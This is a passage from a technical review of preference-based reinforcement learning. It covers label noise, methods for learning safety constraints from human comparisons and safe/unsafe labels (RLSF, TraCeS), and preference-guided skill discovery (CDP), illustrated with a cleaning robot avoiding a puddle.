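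SURF, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds *pseudo-labels*, which are the model's own predictions for pairs that nobody has judged. If the model gives a 0.98 probability that the owner would prefer the first segment, for example, the program can add the pair to the training data as though the owner had chosen that segment. SURF also trims labelled segments to make extra training examples. Neither step adds information about what the owner wants, and training on a confident mistake can reinforce it. In tests by Bai and colleagues, SURF averaged 43% of the score achieved by training on the true reward, below PEBBLE's 53%. Bai and colleagues developed a competing method and used very few labels, so SURF may do better in other tests.

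STAR deals with scarce labels by making the model less sure of them. Bai and colleagues replace a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. The best-fitting difference between the two totals is then

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 2.9 for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. This stops the scores from spreading without limit. Tasks with few labels did best with a larger $\varepsilon$, and tasks with many labels did best with a smaller one. STAR also penalises the policy for straying from actions whose value its stored experience supports. On the sweeping task, the full method succeeded in 81% of trials. Removing the smoothing lowered this to 60%, and removing both measures lowered it to 42%.

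### Labellers who make mistakes

A labeller program that always prefers the higher total reward is a poor stand-in for a person. B-Pref changes it in five ways, one at a time:

- The **mistaken** labeller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The **random** labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- The **short-sighted** labeller discounts each earlier step by a further 10%, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.
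- The **indifferent** labeller declares a tie when the totals are close.
- The **skipping** labeller refuses to answer when both totals are low.

The last two need a cut-off, which Lee and colleagues set at 10% of the current policy's average reward over a segment of that length. If a policy earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment earns 25 on average, so the cut-off is 2.5. The cut-off therefore rises as the agent improves.

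PEBBLE and the modernised 2017 method both often performed poorly when the labeller gave wrong answers, as the mistaken and random labellers did. Ties and refusals did much less harm, and in the four-legged walking task they were more useful than a definite answer to every question. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the short-sighted labeller, and they did not test a labeller with several faults at once, as a tired person would have.

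Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of the answers in comparisons from 100 annotators, on top of any errors already there. Each additional 10% of labels reversed lowered the score of their own method, PrefMoE, by about 3.4 points on the standard scale. PrefMMT, which uses one scoring component instead of PrefMoE's four, lost about 6.8 points. With 30% of the labels reversed, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and PrefMMT kept 74%.

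RIME, a 2024 method that filters suspicious labels, lost only about 2.5 points per 10%, though it started from a much lower score. Yuan and colleagues adapted it to a fixed set of labels. It leaves out answers that disagree with an ensemble's predictions, and temporarily reverses an answer if the ensemble gives it a probability of less than about 0.1%. The filter did worse than a plain reward network on three of five robot-arm tasks, where the human labels were fairly consistent. Yuan and colleagues think it discarded honest answers to close questions.

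Assuming that labellers sometimes answer at random already reduces the influence of a label that corrects a dangerous mistake. A filter like RIME's may reverse such a label and train on the opposite answer, which is a more serious risk for a safety limit. It seems safer to ask the owner to compare a suspicious pair again than to reverse the label automatically.

Smoothing the labels also does little to remedy wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried $\varepsilon=0.05$ with the mistaken labeller on a walking task and found only a marginal gain. This is probably because smoothing reduces the gradient only from nearly 1 to 0.95 when the model is almost certain of the right answer and the labeller picks the wrong one. Assuming that the labeller occasionally answers at random reduces it almost to zero. Smoothing can still stop a model from becoming too confident about a few correct labels, as in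 STAR.

Disagreement between people is harder to simulate than mistakes. Yuan and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100. PrefMMT and PrefMoE did about equally well with ten annotators, but as more were added, PrefMMT's performance fell sharply while PrefMoE's hardly changed. This suggests that some apparent noise comes from people applying different standards, although the study does not measure how often two annotators disagree or how often one person contradicts an earlier answer. When human labels fell short on Atari, Christiano and colleagues suspected error and inconsistency among contractors, as well as uneven working hours, which could bunch the labels around a narrow range of behaviour.

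For the room, having a single owner avoids disagreement between people, but the owner's answers can still contradict each other over time. Asking some questions twice would at least measure these contradictions, but it would mean asking fewer new questions.

### Combining old comparisons with new questions

An owner may already have a set of comparisons, perhaps from an earlier robot or from people of uncertain reliability. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, worked out how much such a set can help. Their method is called posterior sampling for preference learning. It starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and over possible ways the environment works, and uses the old comparisons to narrow it. It then repeats four steps:

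1. draw two guesses about the reward and the environment from the distribution;
2. compute the best policy for each guess;
3. run each policy once and ask the labeller which trajectory is better;
4. update the distribution with the answer and the observed movements.

As long as the guesses differ, the policies tend to differ too, so uncertainty leads the method to explore without a separate bonus. At the end, the method returns the best policy for the most probable guess.

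Agnihotri and colleagues prove a limit on the *shortfall*, the average reward that this final policy loses compared with the best possible one. Suppose there are $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps in a trajectory, $N$ old comparisons and $K$ new ones. With probability at least $1-3\delta_1$, the shortfall is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\ln(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\big(1+\ln(SAH/\delta_1)\big)-\ln(SAH/\delta_1)}},$$

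where

$$\delta_2=2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2}+e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4}$$

and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the chance that the labeller preferred the worse trajectory in an old comparison. Leaving out the logarithms, the limit on the shortfall is proportional to $S\sqrt{\delta_2AH^3/K}$. Halving it takes four times as many new comparisons, and so does keeping it constant when the number of states doubles.

The value of the old comparisons depends heavily on who gave them. The second term of $\delta_2$ dominates in most cases of interest, and a set with $\gamma=0.4$ needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons as a set with $\gamma=0.1$ to reduce that term by the same amount.

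These guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The reward is a weighted sum of features that the program already knows.
- The labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, using a possibly inaccurate version of the true reward, and is decisive enough for the proof to apply.
- Some policy can reach every state at every step, and the best policy also has some chance of doing so.

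A robot moving continuously through a room does not meet the first assumption, and an owner who judges by regret may not meet the third. Agnihotri and colleagues note that sparse old data weaken the guarantee, but the formula includes the number of old comparisons and not how much of the environment they cover. Under the formula, a thousand comparisons on dry floor could count as much as a thousand spread across the room.

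The exact calculation is also too hard for most problems, so the practical version repeatedly refits the model to random selections of the data, keeping each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6. In two small standard problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, the shortfall decreased as the old set grew and as its simulated labellers became more reliable. The method also did better on both problems than two earlier algorithms, one of which had no access to the old comparisons.

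### What a constraint needs

All these methods aim to find good behaviour with as few questions as possible. A constraint needs different information, because it has to separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. Suppose the robot can cross the room in five ways, ranked from A, the best, to E, the worst, and the owner would accept A, B and C. To use the score as a goal, the program only has to establish that A beats each of the others, which takes four comparisons. Those comparisons don't establish whether C is better than D, and a model that reverses the two would still send the robot along the best route.

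The same reversal would break a constraint, because the check would then allow D and block C. Four other comparisons would separate the acceptable crossings from the unacceptable ones: A with C, B with C, C with D, and D with E. The order of A and B no longer matters. But the owner would still have to say that the limit falls between C and D.

For a constraint, then, the program should ask about segments that might fall on either side of the limit. An ensemble could help identify these too. If two networks score a crossing just above a provisional threshold and the third scores it well below, the program could pair that crossing with one the owner has already accepted or rejected. It could leave disagreements about which of two excellent crossings is smoother until later. None of the experiments above tested this rule.

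Several methods that reduce the number of labels needed when the score is a goal become risky when it is a limit. Refusing to compare two bad segments helped on four-legged walking, but it removes evidence about how bad behaviour differs from barely acceptable behaviour. Taking every new pair from the current policy has a similar effect, because a robot that obeys its limit soon produces almost no examples of breaking it. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network only on the latest 3,000 labels so it would adapt to new behaviour. If the owner did the same, the labels about the puddle could gradually drop out of the training data.

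The failed Pong agent illustrates the difference. Its preference model was trained on early labels, from when the agent often played badly, and had learned to penalize losing points but not to reward scoring them. The model was useless as a goal, but its penalty for losing points might have been most of what was needed to constrain an agent pursuing some other objective.

An owner building a constraint should therefore keep the early labels and continue collecting bad examples throughout training. Untrained policies supply some, and PEBBLE's exploration supplies more, since a robot that seeks unfamiliar states will eventually drive into the puddle and over the cables. This is useful in a simulator but dangerous in a real room. RLSF, a method for learning safety costs from feedback, selects novel trajectories for labelling. Novelty alone doesn't guarantee a mixture of safe and unsafe segments,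 so the owner should also count how many labelled segments fall on each side of the intended limit.

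## Turning a relative score into a limit

The owner needs a limit before counting the segments on each side of it, and comparisons alone can't supply one. For example, a network might score each dry step at 0.1 and each wet step at −0.2. Over ten steps, an entirely dry segment totals 1.0 and a segment with four wet steps totals −0.2. The difference of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77 that the owner prefers the dry segment. If every step scored 0.3 higher, the totals would be 4.0 and 2.8, but the difference and the probability would stay the same.

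Both versions of the score therefore make the same predictions for segments of equal length. But if the owner forbids every step that scores below zero, the original version keeps the robot out of the puddle and the raised version lets it in. Subtracting 0.3 instead would forbid the dry floor as well. More comparisons would not help, because an owner who would accept every crossing can rank them in the same order as one who would reject them all.

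When the segments differ in length, an amount added to every step's score no longer cancels. Adding 0.3 per step to a crossing of 70 steps and one of 50 changes the difference between their totals by 6, so the labels restrict how large the added amount can be. But a score of zero then marks a step that people would neither add to a run nor remove from it. If the owner is in a hurry and prefers 50 dry steps to 70, dry steps get negative scores, even though nothing is wrong with dry floor. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) divides each total by the number of steps when runs differ in length, which removes this effect but leaves the zero undetermined again.

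### Rescaling the scores

One common response is to rescale the scores of all the states the agent has visited so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\tilde r(s)=\frac{\hat r(s)-\hat r_{\min}}{\hat r_{\max}-\hat r_{\min}}.$$

The owner then picks a cut-off, such as 0.5. Hussonnois and colleagues define their preferred region with a threshold on a normalised score. Rescaling is useful because adding a constant to every raw score, or multiplying them all by a positive number, no longer changes which states pass.

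But the cut-off only compares states with one another. Suppose the robot has visited three states with raw scores of −9, −6 and −5. The range is 4, so the rescaled scores are 0, 0.75 and 1, and two states pass a cut-off of 0.5. Those two would pass even if all three were in the puddle and the owner would reject every one, and the first would fail even if the owner would accept all three.

The result also changes as the robot explores. If it finds a much worse state, with a raw score of −25, the state at −9 rises from 0 to 0.8 and passes. If it finds a much better one, with a score of 11, the states at −6 and −5 fall to 0.15 and 0.2 and fail. A single extreme score can cause these changes, even when it is the network's mistake. Rescaling to a mean of zero has a similar weakness, because zero then represents average behaviour, which may be terrible early in training.

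Rescaling can still work if the owner looks at examples on both sides of the cut-off, moves the cut-off until each example is on the correct side, and then keeps the minimum and maximum fixed. But this means the owner is supplying absolute judgments.

### An imagined trajectory at the limit

Those judgments can be used while fitting the model. After comparing two trajectories, the labeller marks each one as safe or unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats each mark as another comparison, between the trajectory and an imagined one exactly at the limit. Safe RLHF, a method for language models, also combines comparisons with safety labels.

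Let $\hat C(\tau)$ be the total learned cost of a trajectory $\tau$. Lower costs are better, so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$\hat P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau^2)-\hat C(\tau^1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. Call the imagined trajectory $\tau_{\text{lim}}$ and set its learned cost to zero. Calling $\tau$ safe then amounts to preferring it to $\tau_{\text{lim}}$, which gives

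$$\hat P(\tau\text{ is safe})=\sigma\big(0-\hat C(\tau)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau)}}.$$

Write $\epsilon=1$ for a safe label and $\epsilon=0$ for an unsafe one. The cross-entropy loss for the label is

$$-\big[\epsilon\log\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau))\big].$$

Training adds this to the loss from the pairs. Nobody has to find the imagined trajectory or watch it.

Adding a constant to the cost of every step now changes the loss. Suppose a 100-step trajectory has a learned cost of −1.5, so the model gives a probability of 0.82 that it is safe. If the owner calls it safe, the loss is 0.20. Adding 0.02 to the cost of every step raises the total to 0.5, which lowers the probability to 0.38 and raises the loss to 0.97. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length do not change.

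The zero applies to whole trajectories, so it should not be used to judge single steps. If the owner allows ten wet steps in a run of 1,000, a cost of 0.99 for each wet step and −0.01 for each dry one gives a total of exactly zero at the limit. Forbidding every step with a positive cost would keep the robot out of the puddle, which is stricter than the owner intended. Applying the zero to 100-step segments would rule out a segment with only two wet steps. The limit is therefore safest on runs about as long as those the labellers judged.

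A model may put every labelled trajectory on the correct side of zero and still get the distances from zero wrong. This matters when the limit applies to an average, so Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" to the loss.

### Labelling segments without pairs

Another option is to replace comparisons with safety labels. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) developed RLSF, in which an evaluator watches a trajectory and labels each segment safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. They chose this rule because they expected people to apply it more consistently than a count of unsafe states or a general impression. RLSF learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step, but the owner must already know how much total cost to allow.

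Let $p_t$ be the network's probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product

$$\prod_t p_t.$$

Fitting this product directly works poorly for long segments. If the network gives each of 100 steps a 0.95 probability of being safe, the product is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. An "unsafe" label then has a probability of 0.994, so the loss and its gradients are almost zero, and the network learns almost nothing about which steps were unsafe. If each step instead has a probability of 0.9999, the product is 0.99, and the same label produces a gradient of about 100 for every step. When Chirra and colleagues tested this, the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

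They use a *surrogate loss* instead, which copies the segment's label to each of its steps. With $y=1$ for a safe segment and $y=0$ for an unsafe one, it is

$$-\Big[y\sum_t\log p_t+(1-y)\sum_t\log(1-p_t)\Big].$$

For an unsafe segment, the surrogate loss replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe with the probability that every step is. The second probability is never larger than the first, so reducing the surrogate loss lowers an upper bound on the original loss.

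Most steps in an unsafe segment may be harmless, so many of the copied labels are wrong. The best fit for each step is the share of its appearances that were in safe segments:

$$p^*=\frac{\text{appearances in safe segments}}{\text{appearances in safe segments}+\text{appearances in unsafe segments}}.$$

RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments is below one half. Suppose open floor appears 200 times in safe segments and 90 times in unsafe ones. Its share is 0.69, so its cost is 0. A wet step appears only in unsafe segments, so its share is 0 and its cost is 1. Dry floor beside the puddle might appear 20 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones, often just before the robot drives in. Its share is 0.25, so RLSF counts it as unsafe although it is dry.

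The only errors in this best fit are costs assigned to some safe steps. Every unsafe step gets a cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. Chirra and colleagues prove this for error-free labels that cover every state and action. In practice, a dangerous state that the evaluator saw once and wrongly judged safe would have a share of 1, and a network can also err about states that no evaluator saw.

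Too much caution can reinforce itself, because the policy avoids areas where the learned cost is too high and so collects no evidence to correct it. If the cost is too low, the policy tends to visit, and those visits then get labeled. When Chirra and colleagues kept labels for only about 100,000 steps, or two rounds of data collection, the policy became overly cautious, which is another reason to keep old labels.

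To choose which trajectories the evaluator sees, RLSF converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share. A state is *novel* if no state with its code has appeared in a labelled trajectory, and RLSF asks about every trajectory with enough novel states. It asks fewer questions as the policy settles down, without a preset schedule. In one comparison, averaged over three runs, this method used about 1,950 questions and gave better results than choosing trajectories at random or by the network's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000.

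A program that knew the true cost gave all the labels in the experiments. The table below compares RLSF with a standard algorithm that had the true cost and raised its penalty until the policy met the limit. RLSF's figures are averages over six runs, while the standard algorithm's are from its best run. Where the limit is zero, the cost is the percentage of steps that broke the rule. Walker2d and HalfCheetah are running robots with a speed limit.

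| Task | Limit | RLSF: reward; cost | True cost known: reward; cost | Trajectories labelled | Steps per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0 | 36.4; 1.9% | 45.3; 0.4% | 890 | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 2,113; 0.06% | 2,787; 0.42% | 4,113 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 2,783; 0.05% | 2,947; 0.16% | 4,170 | 1,000 |
| Point Goal | 40 | 24.7; 35.1 | 26.2; 34.2 | 7,892 | 1 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 24.3; 41.3 | 27.4; 41.7 | 3,867 | 1 |
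| Point Push | 35 | 2.7; 30.5 | 6.0; 26.1 | 6,409 | 1 |

The Walker2d result is the most impressive, because one yes-or-no answer per 1,000 steps was enough to come close to training with the true cost. The results on Goal, the task most like the room, are less practical because the robot touches hazards so briefly that Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step, or 7.9 million labels for Point Goal. A person giving one label per second without a break would need 91 days.

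Longer segments would require fewer labels but make the learned cost overestimate the true cost by more. When Chirra and colleagues tried them on Point Goal, the overestimates grew and performance dropped significantly. Li and colleagues ran RLSF on Goal with a limit of 20, and its policies had an average cost of 8.2 and a reward of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for training on the true cost. They think learning from segments caused the overestimates. An owner could raise the limit to compensate, and this improved the reward on Car Circle, where a small car circles between two boundaries. But the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which the owner doesn't know.

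The learned cost carried over from one robot to another. Chirra and colleagues trained it with the simple Point robot, leaving out readings of the robot's own movement, and then used it to train the four-legged Doggo without new labels. On Goal, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3 when trained with the learned cost, and 1.45 at a cost of 40.9 when trained with the true cost. This somewhat supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a cost is easier to reuse than a reward, although the task stayed the same.

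### Assigning blame within a run

RLSF's labelling rule doesn't suit an owner who tolerates a few wet steps. A run with eight might be acceptable and a run with twelve unacceptable, though no single step would make a run unacceptable on its own. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns from labels on whole runs, without knowing the cost of a step or the total allowed. It assumes that a violation is permanent, so once a run exceeds the allowance, nothing the robot does later can make it acceptable again.

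The model estimates the probability that a run is still acceptable after each step. Each step's factor is the new probability divided by the previous one. Suppose the probability is 0.98 after step 40, 0.96 after step 41 and 0.24 after step 42. The factors for the last two steps are 0.98 and 0.25, so step 42 accounts for most of the drop. Multiplying all the factors gives the probability for the whole run. A step's cost is the negative logarithm of its factor, which is 0.02 for step 41 and 1.39 for step 42.

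TraCeS also multiplies probabilities over a long run, but fits the labels directly instead of copying them to each step. To keep training stable, Low and colleagues keep the logarithm of each factor at or above −7. They also use labels from several points in each run. The model keeps a summary of the run so far, so the same wet step can count for almost nothing early on and a great deal when the allowance has run out. The policy also receives this summary because it could not otherwise distinguish the two situations.

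The owner sets the limit as a share of runs. If at least a share $q$ must be acceptable, it is enough that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big]\le-\log q,$$

where $\tilde c_t$ is the cost just defined and the average is over the policy's runs. For $q=0.9$, the limit is 0.105. This follows because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, and it depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. It can be much stricter than the owner asked for. If the model gives 95% of runs a probability of 0.999 and the other 5% a probability of 0.01, the average probability is 0.95, which meets the target. The average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

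In tests on 12 simulated tasks, a program labelled runs using the true cost, with a limit of 25. It gave a label every 20 steps on eight tasks, or 50 labels in a 1,000-step run, and every five steps on the other four. A person could supply these labels by marking the first point where the run became unacceptable. The model had also trained on recorded runs beforehand. The final policies had an average true cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. This was still so when Low and colleagues allowed only 1,000 labelled runs per task, though those policies usually earned less reward. The standard algorithm, given the true cost, averaged above 25 on five tasks.

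For comparison, Low and colleagues built a simpler model that learns a cost for each step and a separate threshold. It stayed below 25 on only five tasks. Adding the same amount to the threshold and the total cost doesn't change the model's predictions, so this model also lacks a fixed zero. That should be harmless, since a constraint depends only on the difference between the total cost and the threshold, but the researchers suspect it made the model's results erratic.

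RLSF ran on eight of the tasks and stayed below 25 on seven, often by a wide margin, while TraCeS earned more reward on six. Although RLSF was given the limit, the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because the labels marked when the total cost had crossed that limit, whereas RLSF's own rule is to mark segments that contain an unsafe state.

The costs that TraCeS learned peaked near the step at which the true total crossed the limit. They are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous each step is, because the eleventh wet step gets a much higher cost than the first, although the robot is just as wet. In a small test with human labels, one annotator marked whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories per training run, TraCeS had a higher share of trajectories without a fall than RLSF or the simpler model. A fall is easy to see, so this does not test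 whether people can consistently judge something as vague as "sensible" movement.

### Ranked groups and margins

Papadimitriou and Brown start with a known reward for the task and a list of features that might carry a penalty, such as being in the orange or red area. A person sorts recorded runs into ordered groups, such as good, bad and very bad, instead of judging them one at a time. The program then treats every pair of runs from different groups as a comparison. In one experiment, 180 runs in three equal groups gave 10,800 comparisons.

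Ordinary comparisons record which run is better but not by how much, so a program may learn that driving over a cable is only slightly worse than clipping the puddle. Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a *margin* $m$ from the better run's advantage:

$$\hat P(\tau^i\succ\tau^j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\bar r_i-\beta\bar r_j-m)}}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is a run's average reward per step, including penalties, and $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow it. If $\beta\bar r_i$ exceeds $\beta\bar r_j$ by 2, the probability of choosing run $i$ over run $j$ is 0.88 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 2. With the margin, fitting the same labels therefore requires a wider reward gap between the two runs. The person gives a rough ratio for the gaps between groups, and the program tries different margins until the gaps in learned reward have about that ratio.

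Each feature has a penalty and a switch that turns the penalty on or off. The program repeatedly flips one switch or changes one penalty at random. It keeps the change if it makes the labels more likely. Otherwise it keeps the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. Over enough steps, the program visits each set of constraints in proportion to how well it explains the labels, and it returns the set that explains them best.

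In a simulated navigation task with true penalties of 10 and 100, the method identified the two forbidden areas even without margins. An earlier Bayesian method without switches also penalised two harmless features. One of these has the value 1 at every step until the agent arrives, so a penalty on it lowers the reward at nearly every step by the same amount. This is probably another effect of the missing zero, since comparisons of averages can hardly detect such a change. A switch lets the program set the penalty to exactly zero. Margins improved the penalty estimates, but the ratio they relied on came from the true rewards and not from a person.

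The method also located a hidden boundary for two simulated running robots. Given 100 good runs and 100 bad ones for each robot, it had mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20. A method that learns only from demonstrations had errors of 70 and 103 and took six to seven times as long. The demonstration-only method received 200 good runs and no bad ones, so the gap in accuracy partly reflects the value of bad examples.

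The method learns a set of penalties. The owner could turn them into a limit by forbidding every penalised feature, but a penalty of 10 for a wet step does not indicate how many wet steps are acceptable.

### What the labeller has to do

The owner can compare two crossings by judging which is better, without remembering earlier answers. Labeling a crossing as safe or unsafe requires watching only one recording, but the owner has to keep the same standard from one day to the next.

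Chirra and colleagues, citing Christiano and colleagues, argue that people find yes-or-no labels more intuitive than numbers and give them more consistently. But the earlier work found comparisons easier than numerical scores, which doesn't show that safe-or-unsafe labels are easier too. People probably apply a safety standard more consistently when they can see the answer, as with "Did it touch the water?" If the question is "Was that acceptable?", the owner may become more lenient after an hour of terrible crossings. Low and colleagues suggest graded scores or short notes on what went wrong as richer feedback, though these take longer to give.

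Safety labels also become outdated if the owner's standard changes. They show which side of the old limit each crossing was on, but not how crossings on the same side rank, so a stricter limit needs new labels. Comparisons already provide that ranking, so the owner only has to move the limit.

This suggests using comparisons to rank trajectories and a few safety labels to set the limit. If a model has ranked 1,000 crossings correctly, the owner can label the middle one safe or unsafe, then the middle one of whichever half must contain the limit, and so on. Ten labels are enough to find the limit. The last few are for crossings very close to it, where the owner is most likely to hesitate and the model's ranking is least reliable, so it would be sensible to ask for several labels there and set the threshold on the cautious side.

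## Restricting exploration to regions people prefer

The owner can use the score and threshold to influence which skills the robot teaches itself before it has a task. Each skill is a variant of the robot's policy, selected by a code $z$. A controller can later choose among these skills for a given task.

### Learning skills without a task

*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) describes DIAYN, a widely used method for learning skills without a task reward. At the start of each run, a program draws a random code, which the policy takes as an input throughout the run. A second network, the *discriminator*, guesses the code from a state the robot visited. The robot earns more reward when the discriminator gives the right code a higher probability. If one code always leads to the north wall and another to the east wall, the codes are easy to guess and both skills earn a high reward, whether or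 not either wall is a good place for the robot to be.

This training raises the *mutual information* between states and skills, which is how much seeing the robot's state reduces uncertainty about which skill it is using. Write $S$ for the state, $Z$ for the code and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Then

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z),$$

where $H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the code that remains once the state is known. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the right-hand form is large when the skills together visit many states but each skill visits few. DIAYN also rewards $H(A\mid S,Z)$, the randomness of each skill's actions, so a skill acts as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

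Suppose the floor has 100 tiles and the robot uses four skills equally often. If each skill evenly covers its own quarter of the room, then $H(S)=\log_2 100=6.64$ bits and $H(S\mid Z)=\log_2 25=4.64$ bits, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If each skill instead stays on a single tile in its own corner, then $H(S)=2$ bits and $H(S\mid Z)=0$, so the mutual information is still 2 bits, even if one of the four tiles is in the puddle. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) also objects that mutual information can rank two sets of skills equally when one explores much better.

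The reward also discourages the robot from going anywhere new. With four skills, the robot earns $\log_2 4=2$ on a tile that only the current skill visits. On a tile that no skill has visited, an ideal discriminator can only give each code a probability of one quarter, so the robot earns nothing. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) describes this problem and splits the work into three stages. The robot first explores by any available method. A program then sorts the visited states into groups, and finally trains one skill to reach each group.

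Better exploration makes the safety problem worse. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave several methods one point for each safe square that a simulated four-legged robot visited and subtracted one for each unsafe square. In a task where the robot was supposed to head north, DIAYN scored −4, a sign that it hardly left its starting point. METRA, a later method that rewards skills for travelling far, scored −1,426. Other skills are harmless to bystanders but useless. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang (2025) describes a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in every direction because this made its skills easy to tell apart.

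### Controlled Diversity with Preference

Hussonnois and colleagues try to control this with their method, Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), by changing which states the skills can stand for. An earlier method, *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021), steered skills towards states that experts had visited, which required recordings of experts. CDP needs only comparisons between the robot's own trajectories. It starts from the three-stage method above but merges exploring and sorting into one loop:

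1. The robot draws a code, acts on it and stores the states it visits.
2. At intervals, the program draws pairs of segments from the store and asks a labeller which is better.
3. It refits the learned reward $\hat r$ to the answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. This reward scores states alone, without actions.
4. It keeps the stored states whose score is high enough.
5. It trains the discriminator on those states only.
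6. The robot goes back to exploring, with a reward that uses the new scores and the new discriminator.

The states that survive step 4 form the *preferred region*,

$$\hat S=\{s\in\mathcal B:\ \tilde r(s)\ge\beta\},$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the store, $\tilde r$ is the learned reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is the threshold.

Unlike DIAYN's discriminator, CDP's compresses each state into one of a fixed list of codes and is trained to rebuild the state from the code. This teaches it $q(s\mid z)$, which measures how typical state $s$ is of code $z$. Its training data come only from the preferred region, so each code comes to represent a patch of that region. If the region is a clean corner of the room and there are ten codes, each code might cover about a tenth of the corner.

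While exploring with code $z$, the robot earns

$$r_z(s)=\underbrace{\hat r(s)}_{\text{preferred}}-\underbrace{\log\rho_z(s)}_{\text{rarely visited}}+\underbrace{\log q(s\mid z)}_{\text{distinct}},$$

where $\rho_z(s)$ is how often that skill visits $s$. The preference term favours states that people like. The rarity term grows as visits become less frequent, so it sends the robot to places it has neglected. The distinctness term draws each skill to its own patch of the preferred region. When exploration is over, the program trains the final skills on the distinctness term alone.

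CDP needs one more change for robots with many joints. MuJoCo describes such a robot by a list of joint positions and velocities, and a discriminator can easily separate dozens of motionless poses that look the same to a person. The learned reward offers a better description. Write the reward network as

$$\hat r(s)=h(f(s)),$$

where $h$ is the output layer and $f$ is everything before it. The numbers $f(s)$ in the last hidden layer are what the network uses to predict preferences, so they should capture the features that people care about. The program gives the discriminator $f(s)$ in place of $s$, and this requires no extra training.

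This description probably has a weakness, because nothing in the reward network's training preserves differences that don't affect preferences. If the owner likes the east and west walls equally, $f(s)$ may hardly distinguish them, and the robot would have little incentive to learn a separate skill for each. The skills could then differ mainly in how much people like them.

### The room and the half-cheetah

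A program gave all the labels in these experiments. In the simpler environment, the robot is a point in a walled two-dimensional room. It starts in the middle, moves for 100 steps and observes only its coordinates. The program's labels favour states close to a goal, and the preferred region is the top right corner.

Hussonnois and colleagues first tested the threshold by assuming that the robot had already visited the whole room and using the true reward in place of a learned one. The skills spread evenly over the room without the threshold, but all went to the top right corner with it. The threshold therefore works when the reward is perfect, but this test doesn't show how well the reward can be learned from comparisons.

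They then had the robot explore for itself and learn the reward from simulated labels. They compared CDP with state marginal matching, a method that rewards rare states and distinct skills, and with a version of that method that also received the learned preference reward. CDP's trajectories had the highest average return under the true reward. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the plain version was unfair because it had no information about preferences. The comparison with the second version is more useful because it had the same kind of information as CDP. Its skills still ended up scattered around the room, while CDP's tended to finish in or near the corner.

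The first two terms of CDP's reward suggest why adding a preference bonus did so little by itself. A skill that maximised only those two terms on average would visit states in proportion to

$$\rho_z(s)\propto e^{\hat r(s)}.$$

If the scores run from 0 to 1, the robot would visit the best spot in the room only 2.7 times as often as the worst, but 148 times as often if they run from 0 to 5. How strongly the scores steer the robot therefore depends on their spread, which the owner never chose. Training the discriminator on the preferred region adds a pull that does not depend on this spread.

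The harder environment used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The labeller preferred it to run backwards as far as possible, the opposite of its usual task. When the discriminator received the raw state, the robot learned no relevant skills. When the discriminator received the last hidden layer instead, the robot learned to run backwards at a variety of speeds, much as it did when the researchers had the discriminator use velocity. This was a favourable case, because the labeller rewarded backward speed. In the two-dimensional room, using the hidden layer produced skills similar to those learned using the coordinates, though with noisier paths.

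In the room, a low $\beta$ left some skills far from the goal, and a high $\beta$ gathered them around it. On the half-cheetah, a low value produced short-distance skills, which are easier to learn, and a high value produced long-distance ones. Speed varied most across skills at $\beta=0.5$. Hussonnois and colleagues suggest 0.5 for users who want variety and a higher value for those who want skills closer to the task.

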